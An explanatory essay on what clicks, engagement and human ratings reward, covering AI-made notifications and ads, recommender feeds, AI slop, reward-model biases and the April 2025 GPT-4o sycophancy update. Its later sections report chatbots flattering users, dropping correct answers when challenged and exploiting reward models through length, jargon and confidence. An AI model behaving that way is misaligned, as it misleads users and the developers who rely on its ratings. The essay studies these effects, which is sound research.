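The Chinese video platform Kuaishou uses a system called PushGen to write the phone notifications that invite people to watch a video. As Bie, Cao and colleagues explain in *PushGen* (2026), a language model writes several notifications for each video, in styles such as suspense, emotion and practical advice, and a reward model picks the one most likely to attract clicks. Where PushGen replaced an earlier AI system, the click rate rose by 14%. The number of daily users rose by only 0.067%, but on a platform with over 400 million daily users, that is more than 250,000 people.

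### Damage seen and damage foreseen

The clearest damage in these projects happened during training. As Meta trained AdLlama for longer, the reward model's scores kept rising, but after a certain point the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to flaws in the reward model. They released a version from before the decline, chosen with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human ratings. Because the training exploited a reward model standing in for Facebook's readers, the result doesn't show that the readers themselves would have clicked on repetitive text.

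Lee and colleagues measured a similar effect. They let one predictor guide the rewriting, then used a second predictor, trained on different experiments, to score the gain over the first versions. A gain of about 0.3 corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons.

| Rounds of refinement | Score from the guiding predictor | Score from the independent predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
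| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The second round raised the guiding predictor's score slightly, but the independent score fell by more than a third. Meta therefore used a single round in its field tests.

Bie and colleagues at Kuaishou report that people click much more readily on notifications that mention a pop idol or a specific number. Mentioning an idol is harmless if the idol is in the video. But the reward model compares only the texts of two notifications, so it cannot check a name against the video, and a false name can score as well as a true one. The researchers warn that a generator trained directly on these scores could learn to invent facts. They explored such training but kept it out of the product, where the reward model only chooses between finished texts. Their warning is a prediction, since they give no count of invented names or numbers.

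Choosing between finished texts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1% of candidates name an idol who isn't in the video, no other candidates name anyone, and the reward model always scores candidates with a name higher. If the system sends the highest-scoring of six candidates for each video, almost 6% of notifications will name an idol who isn't in it.

People who open a video to see an idol soon notice that the idol isn't there, and Kuaishou can detect their disappointment when they leave early. PushGen already uses some of this information. Its engineers trained the generator only on past notifications that led more than half of viewers to watch for a long time and fewer than 40% to leave quickly. But they trained the reward model, which makes the final choice, on clicks alone.

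### Videos made from viewers' reactions

By 2026 the same methods had reached video. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song et al., 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that makes advertisements for TikTok. One model chooses an approach, such as re-editing the advertiser's footage or generating new scenes, and writes a detailed plan. Video generators and editing software then carry out the plan. To collect training data, ByteDance showed 12 videos for each product to randomly chosen users, then compared the video with the highest click rate to the one with the lowest.

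Bu and colleagues note that a video can do well despite visual glitches or because of clickbait, so they added a second reward model, trained on human judgements of quality. When used to predict which of two videos had received more clicks, this quality model was right only 53% of the time, which suggests that quality and clicks were only weakly related among these videos.

They also trained versions of the system on each reward separately. The table shows how often each version's videos beat those of the untrained system, according to the two reward models.

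| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Bu and colleagues call this a trade-off, but training on clicks alone left the videos about as good as before by the quality standard. The evidence is limited because the reward models used for training were also used to score the results, so any flaw that both models miss would not show up in the scores.

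A test on TikTok users gives better evidence. The version trained on both rewards raised the click rate by 2.72% compared with the untrained system. The share of clicks that led to a purchase or another desired action also rose, by 2.63%. It would have fallen by about 2.6% if the additional clicks had all come from people who then lost interest. The additional clicks therefore don't seem to come from clickbait, although the quality reward may be part of the reason, and people can regret a purchase too.

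*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which makes personalized video advertisements. The system predicts from a person's history what content and style they will like, expresses the prediction as a series of codes, and turns the codes into a video. Its main reward combines viewers' reactions, such as clicks, likes and purchases, with predictions of those reactions, subject to minimum standards of quality and relevance. Generating a video takes too long to do while the viewer waits, so the system shows the closest video it already has and queues the new one to be made later.

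The full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over a strong existing recommender. Better codes raised it by 0.90% without any generated videos, which leaves about 1% for the videos. Revenue measures the platform's gain, but Cheng and colleagues do not report whether viewers were glad they had watched.

Personalized videos could make exploitation harder to notice. A system that generates videos for one person can repeatedly cater to that person's quirks and, unlike Picbreeder, may never show the results to anyone without those quirks. Cheng and colleagues did not test this possibility.

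### Do clicks always favour the loud?

A search for clicks need not end in garishness like that of Ascend's neon boxes. After engineers trained PushGen's generator on past notifications, practical advice rose from 4.1% to 10.8% of the AI-written notifications that beat the old ones, while suspense hardly changed, from 13.6% to 14.2%. The share of all videos with a suspenseful AI-written notification did almost double, from 6% to 11.8%, but mainly because the trained generator beat the old notifications for 83% of videos instead of 44%.

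A field study by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura in *Marketing Science* offers clearer evidence against the loudness theory. The publisher's summary, *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (INFORMS, 2026), describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor activities company. Marketers generated nature scenes with AI, checked them against the company's brand standards, and field-tested them to learn which performed well. The resulting images had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images and 0.78% for AI images optimised only for beauty.

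Eighteen months later, without any retraining, the system's images still led the company's current human-designed campaign, by 3.38% to 3.24%. A novelty effect would probably have worn off by then. The lead had shrunk from about 50% to 4%, but the season and the human competition had also changed, so the two figures are hard to compare. Marketers had also removed unsuitable images before the public saw them. The study therefore shows that the system's images can win clicks within a brand's limits, but it did not test what clicks would have selected without those limits.

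Looking artificial can even reduce clicks. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied advertisements from 2023 on news sites and other websites in *AI in disguise*. The AI-made images came from a general-purpose generator that had not learned from clicks. They were matched with human-made images that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. Overall, the two kinds had similar click rates.

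They then asked five people to rate how artificial each image looked. AI-made images that looked AI-made had a click rate of 0.62%, compared with 0.79% for other AI-made images and 0.67% for human-made images that didn't look AI-made. Intense colours made an image look artificial, whereas large faces and a high beauty score made it look human-made. The kind of colour that helped people notice a search box might therefore put them off an advertisement. However, the researchers didn't vary the images' appearance at random, so the artificial-looking ones may have had other faults that the statistical controls missed.

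The platform did not tell viewers which images were AI-made, so some may have clicked because they mistook a generated face for a photograph of a real person. Among advertisements meant to sell something, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-made and other images in the share of clicks that led to a purchase, so there is no sign that clicks on AI-made images were worth less to the advertisers. A platform could test whether the clicks depended on a false impression by labeling a random half of its AI-made images and checking whether the labeled ones keep their advantage in clicks.

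## How do recommender feeds shape what people and AI tools make for them?

A recommender feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform picks for each user. Some platforms train their own models on clicks, but most of what appears in a feed comes from creators whom the platform doesn't train. The feed and its creators still form a search, in which the generator is the whole population of creators, many of whom now use AI tools. Creators try different topics, titles and styles, the ranking shows some of this work to millions of people and the rest to almost nobody, and creators copy what did well.

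The ranking has great influence because nobody can read more than a small fraction of what others post. On Twitter, now called X, about 42 million daily users wrote some 400 million posts a day, but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A typical platform removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user and ranks them, usually by expected engagement because it earns its money from advertising.

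A new ranking also changes what creators make, so a test that compares two rankings on the same posts misses part of the effect.

### Quality, tricks and three rankings

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this effect as a game between creators. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how many attention tricks, such as sensational wording, to put into it. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but users benefit from quality and dislike tricks. The platform removes any item the user would rather skip, then shows the user the highest-scoring item that remains. The creator of that item receives a reward of 1.

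In a simple version, *q* is the amount of quality and *g* the amount of tricks:

- engagement = *q* + *g*
- user's benefit = *q* − *g*/*t* + *a*
- creator's cost = *q* + *cg*

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *a* is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and *c* is the cost of tricks relative to quality.

Suppose two creators compete for one user, *t* and *a* are both 1, and tricks are free. If the platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds tricks until the user is only just willing to look, at *g* = *q* + 1. Engagement is then 2*q* + 1, so the higher-quality item wins. Each creator wants to slightly outdo the other, so neither can settle on a fixed quality. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, both choose *q* at random between 0 and 1. A creator who chooses 0.6 wins 60% of the time, so the expected reward equals the 0.6 spent on quality. Every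 other choice in that range also breaks even. The better of the two items has an average quality of 2/3.

If the platform ranks by quality instead, creators compete in the same way but have no reason to use tricks. Picking at random gives them no reason to make any effort.

| Ranking | Quality of the item shown | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
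| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but the tricks cancel the whole benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that users would be better off with a random choice whenever they all have the same tolerance for tricks and an item made without effort has some value to them. If such an item has no value, users gain nothing under either ranking. When users differ in tolerance, ranking by engagement sometimes serves them better than random choice and sometimes worse.

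Quality and tricks rise together in this model because users put up with more tricks in a better item. A well-researched article can therefore have a lurid headline, so the headline alone is poor evidence that the article is worthless. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of Twitter users. Tweets that readers rated as angrier tended to have more likes, with a weak correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement. But this comparison uses likes as a measure of quality, and anger may attract likes by itself.

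Making tricks harder lowers the average quality that users see, because creators spend part of their effort on tricks. If tricks take half as much effort as quality in the example above, the quality of the item shown falls from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make them easier to game. Higher average quality doesn't guarantee that users are better off, though. In this example, the user's benefit rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, when tricks become harder, because creators sometimes use fewer tricks than the user would tolerate.

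Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. If users' tolerances differ widely, each creator aims at one group and invests little, because they can win only a small share of the audience. Ranking by quality keeps creators competing for the whole audience. A platform that wanted only engagement might therefore get more of it by rewarding quality, if it could measure quality.

The users in this model know what an item is worth to them and skip it if it isn't worth their time. Clickbait often works because real people can't tell in advance whether an item is worth their time, and they also keep watching when they would rather stop.

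### Impulse and the length of a session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In its model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the user goes straight on to the next one on impulse with probability *m*, the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. It wants another item with probability *s*, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, each item is worth *v* on average. The user could always get a value of 1 by spending the time elsewhere.

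The average session therefore has 1/(1 − *s*) items that the user wants, followed by *m*/(1 − *m*) items that only impulse keeps going. The first kind brings a net gain of *v* − 1 each and the second a loss of 1 each:

net benefit = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − *m*/(1 − *m*)

The table shows what happens if *v* is 2.

| Change to the content | *m* | *s* | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
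| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow until the user gains nothing from them. Beyond that point, the user's considered side decides not to open the app, and engagement drops abruptly to zero. The model thus explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

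More gripping content isn't always worse. Suppose *v* rises from 2 to 2 + *m* because gripping videos are also more enjoyable. Sessions and benefit then grow together until impulse takes over after about 55% of items. The benefit peaks there at 6.5 and falls back to zero at about 90%.

The model treats the preferences of a user's considered side as the user's real ones, though some people would dispute this for an evening spent relaxing with comedy clips. Even if they are right, a click or a longer session can come from either side of the user, so a platform needs other information to tell them apart, such as survey answers or whether people choose to come back.

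### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest with what users said they wanted. As of April 2023, the ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

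The table gives the differences Milli and colleagues found, in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet from the engagement ranking above about 68% of the tweets in the newest-first feed.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
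| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the newest-first feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets. So the ranking seems to have exploited its users to some degree when it chose political tweets. The survey answers are imperfect evidence of informed judgement, because people may say what sounds respectable or answer carelessly after twenty tweets. But participants were at least judging whether they wanted a tweet, which people may never do when they linger on one.

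Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each reader most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Many people apparently want some of the hostility that critics of social media complain about, so a feed that provides it may satisfy their taste while still harming public debate.

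The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers surveyed them at only one point in time. People who post on Twitter may also have learned what kinds of tweets the ranking promotes. If so, their newest tweets already reflect its influence, and the comparison understates the ranking's full effect.

A later study suggests that some kinds of engagement distort a ranking more than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring. They then used a language model to identify the values in posts from accounts the users followed. The values in these posts correlated positively with each user's own (0.30 on average), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated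 negatively (−0.15 on average). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for promoted values was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

Users mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people often reply to argue, the ranking will show them more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and their individual engagement records came from only 149 people.

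### Thousands of headline trials

The news site Upworthy, founded in 2012, deliberately searched for clickable headlines. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for one story, and the site tested the most promising on randomly chosen visitors. Other publishers copied its methods, and Facebook changed its ranking in response.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, in which 53,699 headlines drew about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word adds about 0.03 percentage points.

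That effect is small compared with the other differences between headlines. In one trial, all four headlines contained a negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66% for "Something Incredibly Troubling" to 1.10% for "It Still Crushed Me". Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, so the better headline caused more clicks. But editors chose where to put the negative words, and headlines with more of them may also have been more suspenseful or specific.

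After years of testing, Upworthy's headlines still used slightly more positive words than negative ones. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study of headline experiments, describes a similar conflict in earlier research, where people tend to use positive language but bad news affects their attitudes more. Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged, and Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that its style worked best while it was new.

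The trials recorded clicks but not whether readers found the articles worth opening. A grim headline may accurately describe a grim story, so readers' preference for negative words doesn't by itself show that the headlines exploited them.

### How much AI-made video is there?

AI tools let one person try hundreds of variations that would once have taken a team. Critics call the mass-produced, low-effort results *slop*. Any count of slop depends on what the counter considers low-effort. The most detailed counts from 2026 come from Kapwing, which sells video tools.

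Kapwing opened new accounts on TikTok and YouTube and classified the videos each platform showed them. On TikTok, 59% were AI slop, roughly three times the rate on YouTube (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*). On YouTube, slop made up about a fifth of the first 500 Shorts shown, which are the platform's short videos (Monitor, *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*). Kapwing also examined 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 categories (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*) and found the most slop in children's content, followed by science and education, health, and history.

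A new account has no viewing history, so these figures describe what a platform shows a new user. Regular users may see much more or much less, depending on what they watch.

Figures for viewing are even less complete. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube removed 16 channels that together had 4.7 billion views. That shows slop can reach an enormous audience, but it doesn't show slop's share of all viewing, and a view may mean only that a video played before somebody scrolled past it. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) describes creators' fear that a change in how YouTube counts views will bring many more AI slop videos.

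### Can careful work compete?

YouTube allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules but won't pay all of their creators, according to McClure (2026) in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. It requires creators to disclose realistic AI-made content but says that disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or eligibility for payment, according to Cao (2026) in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*.

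Cao argues that when it isn't practical for anyone to check how a work was made, careful and careless work earn the same reward, equal to the average value of all the work. Suppose a carefully researched video is worth 10 and costs 5 to make, while a quick imitation is worth 2 and costs almost nothing. If half of all videos are careful, the reward is 6 and careful creators make a profit. If only a quarter are careful, the reward is 4, so careful creators lose money and leave, which lowers the average further.

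In a feed, however, each video earns its own attention, so a funnier script or a better performance can still help, because viewers notice it while watching. Cao's argument applies best to qualities viewers can't see, such as whether somebody checked the facts. Such qualities are very important in science and health, where Kapwing found a lot of slop.

### Is slop bad for the people who watch it?

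In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2025) argue that slop is worth studying. They describe it as AI-made content that looks competent but lacks substance, takes little effort to make and suits mass production. They think it keeps spreading because it meets real demand. Many people would enjoy things too niche for anyone to make by hand, and AI can make them almost for free.

They also compare slop to kitsch, the low-quality popular art that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939. Greenberg's examples included Norman Rockwell's illustrations and the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's popular music industry. Many people now regard those songs as American classics, and Rockwell has his own museum.

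In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that critics' past mistakes about kitsch prove little, because the same argument could also be used to defend spam. They add that a video made for one viewer may never give people something to talk about together over many years, as kitsch did. They also question Kommers and colleagues' main example, in which a child laughs at an AI video of their own father dancing in his underwear. They point out that nobody has asked the father about it, and that the video hardly fits the definition of slop because it is a private joke with a clear message.

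Some of this dispute is about whether viewers get what they want, and some is about harm to other people. A video that the child still finds funny the next day hasn't exploited the child, though it may have wronged the father. Nishal and colleagues also mention the energy that AI video uses and the human work it may crowd out. Both concerns would remain even if every viewer were satisfied.

False news is a clearer case of exploitation. Stan (2026), in *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, describes channels that draw huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-leaning American states. Viewers who believed such a story would probably withdraw their approval if they learned it was made up.

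Harmless but hypnotic videos are harder to judge. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how ordinary users talk about slop, suggests that rapid scene changes and bright colours can make it difficult to look away, but also that slop may offer escape, information or a sense of connection. Viewing figures can't show which of these keeps people watching, just as session length can't distinguish impulse from considered interest.

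YouTube is testing surveys that ask viewers to help identify slop. Their answers may partly reflect dislike of AI, or of a whole style of video. Creators who never show their faces already complain that the crackdown on slop penalises them too. Asking viewers whether a video was worth their time, without mentioning AI, would be more informative.

Nishal and colleagues argue that platforms create much of the demand for slop by designing their apps for constant use, and even that question wouldn't fully address their argument. Because exposure can shape taste, a fairer test would also ask people who had spent a few months away from the feed whether they wanted it back.

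## Which surface features and flatteries do human ratings reward in chatbots?

In preference training, a preference that raters share can pass into the reward model and then into the chatbot, becoming stronger in the process. If raters pick the longer answer slightly more often, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. Training then pushes the chatbot to write longer answers, whether or not they contain more information.

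*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such traits "survivor features" because they remain when a reward model compresses many human criteria into one number. They are also easy to produce, since adding a paragraph takes less work than improving an argument.

### How answers grew longer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small language models on three sets of preferences. The first came from people comparing answers to general questions, the second from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites, and the third from a program that generated good and bad replies. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

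| Source of the preferences | Length before training | Length after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Generated pairs | 59 | 94 | 27% |

To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. For the human comparisons, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. That figure is rough because training had lengthened the answers so much that few old and new ones fell into the same group. With gentler training, the share was 15%. The technical answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

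In all three sets, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet scores from the reward model trained on human comparisons correlated with length at 0.72. This model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, but only 52.6% after Singhal and colleagues balanced its training pairs by length, so most of its advantage over guessing had come from length.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models judging in place of humans preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the full reward model. These judges may themselves favour longer answers. But they preferred the longest of eight answers from the original model only 48% of the time, even though it was longer than the answers produced by training for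 length, so that training must have changed more than the word count. The researchers suspect that the usual penalty for straying from the original model prevented repetitive padding and led to more descriptive answers.

### Lists, jargon and a confident tone

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

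The researchers then rewrote other answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority view of three people. The models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly agreed. But the models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The five features' correlation with the models' choices averaged +0.36, and their correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12. A chatbot that uses jargon to raise its score from a reward model is therefore exploiting the model more than the raters.

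Reward models can also favor confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models, most of them close to the best at the time. They added a preface such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the preface, even though it would have usefully warned readers. When the correct answer carried the preface, the models' accuracy in picking it dropped by 22.6% on average.

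Fein and colleagues also found that efforts to remove the length bias had sometimes reversed it. They had a language model stretch correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest of the five reward models gave higher scores to the stretched versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage padding, sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

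Penalising length can also strengthen other biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small chatbot with one of these reward models and subtracted points for every token. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale up to 1, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A chatbot can shorten its answers by dropping hedges.

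In another of their tests, eight chatbots replied to people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery too, although it had no measurable effect on flattery in the training experiment.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The best-known early demonstration is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

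- They asked for comments on a poem, argument or maths solution, with or without saying that they liked it. The assistants praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it.
- They answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
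- They credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether human ratings encourage chatbots to flatter users, researchers had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

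Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them, each the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the persuasive answers scored higher far less often, but still 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Paid raters, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder.

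Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and the chatbot was already sycophantic before this stage began. Human ratings are therefore only part of the cause, since a model can also pick up agreeable habits from the text it learned from earlier.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes the habit worse. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers to a prompt get the same score, which is *g* points higher than the score of all correcting answers. If *β* is the strength of training, then:

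odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e<sup>*βg*</sup>

Training that rewards agreement with mistaken users has little to amplify if the chatbot rarely agrees with them at the start. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and agreement earns one extra point. Training at strength 1 raises the rate to 40%, and training at strength 2 raises it to 65%. If the chatbot starts at 0.1%, training at strength 2 raises the rate only to about 0.7%.

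Even if most raters like agreement, that isn't enough to start this process, because a few flatteries that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that people mildly like. In the standard reward model, the average difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of agreement winning. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair, for a log-odds of 0.41 each, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, for −4.6. The average is then slightly negative, so gentle training makes the chatbot agree less.

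Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on prompts in which a user held a false belief. For 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other prompts, it made agreement less common.

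Recent reward models still favour answers that users suggest. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each model answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a user's suggestion. The table shows how often each model then favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
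| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The oldest model followed wrong suggestions about as often as right ones. The others distinguished between them but still followed wrong suggestions in at least 24% of cases. Fein and colleagues weakened the length and confidence biases by removing one direction from the model's internal activity. When they tried this on the bias toward agreement, the model also became worse at agreeing with users who were right.

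Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily stop sycophancy from being rewarded. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of an AI judge that followed written principles. The principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still gave points for it.

### Voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks chatbots by votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. A formula like the one in a reward model then turns the votes into a score for each chatbot. Developers advertise these rankings, so they have a reason to give answers the length and formatting that voters like.

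In August 2024 Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on the site, introduced a correction in *Does style matter?*. It adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + *c* × (style of A − style of B)

Style here covers length and the use of headings, lists and bold text. Each has its own weight *c*, estimated from the votes, and length had by far the largest. Suppose one chatbot beats another 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.25 of that. Subtracting the 0.25 leaves 0.16, so the first chatbot would be expected to win only 54% of the time if both wrote in the same style.

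The correction discounts extra length whether it is padding or explanation, so a chatbot that writes more because it explains more may lose credit it deserves. The correction also covers only the features on its list. Lamparth and colleagues point out that neither Chatbot Arena nor AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that adjusts for length, reports whether other traits, such as confidence or sycophancy, have increased instead.

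Tone is harder to measure than the number of headings. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in a leaderboard based on human votes, and it took second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Leaderboards that use language models as judges may reward flattery even more. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, while three commercial models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time.

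### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

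A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the user ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training favors it instead.

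OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it partly measured the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped to train the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

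By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

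The episode is good evidence that approval of single answers can mislead developers, but weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report what would have happened with the other changes alone. It also did not ask users in the trial whether they still liked the model a week later, which would have tested for exploitation directly.

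### Users and paid raters

Users know what they wanted from a conversation and may later find out whether the advice worked, while a paid rater usually knows neither. But users also have a stake in being told they are right, which a rater judging someone else's quarrel does not have.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers. Raters who share a user's mistake will favour an answer that repeats it, and a rater who wrote the prompt always shares the mistake in it. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same answers to both the prompt's writer and other raters.

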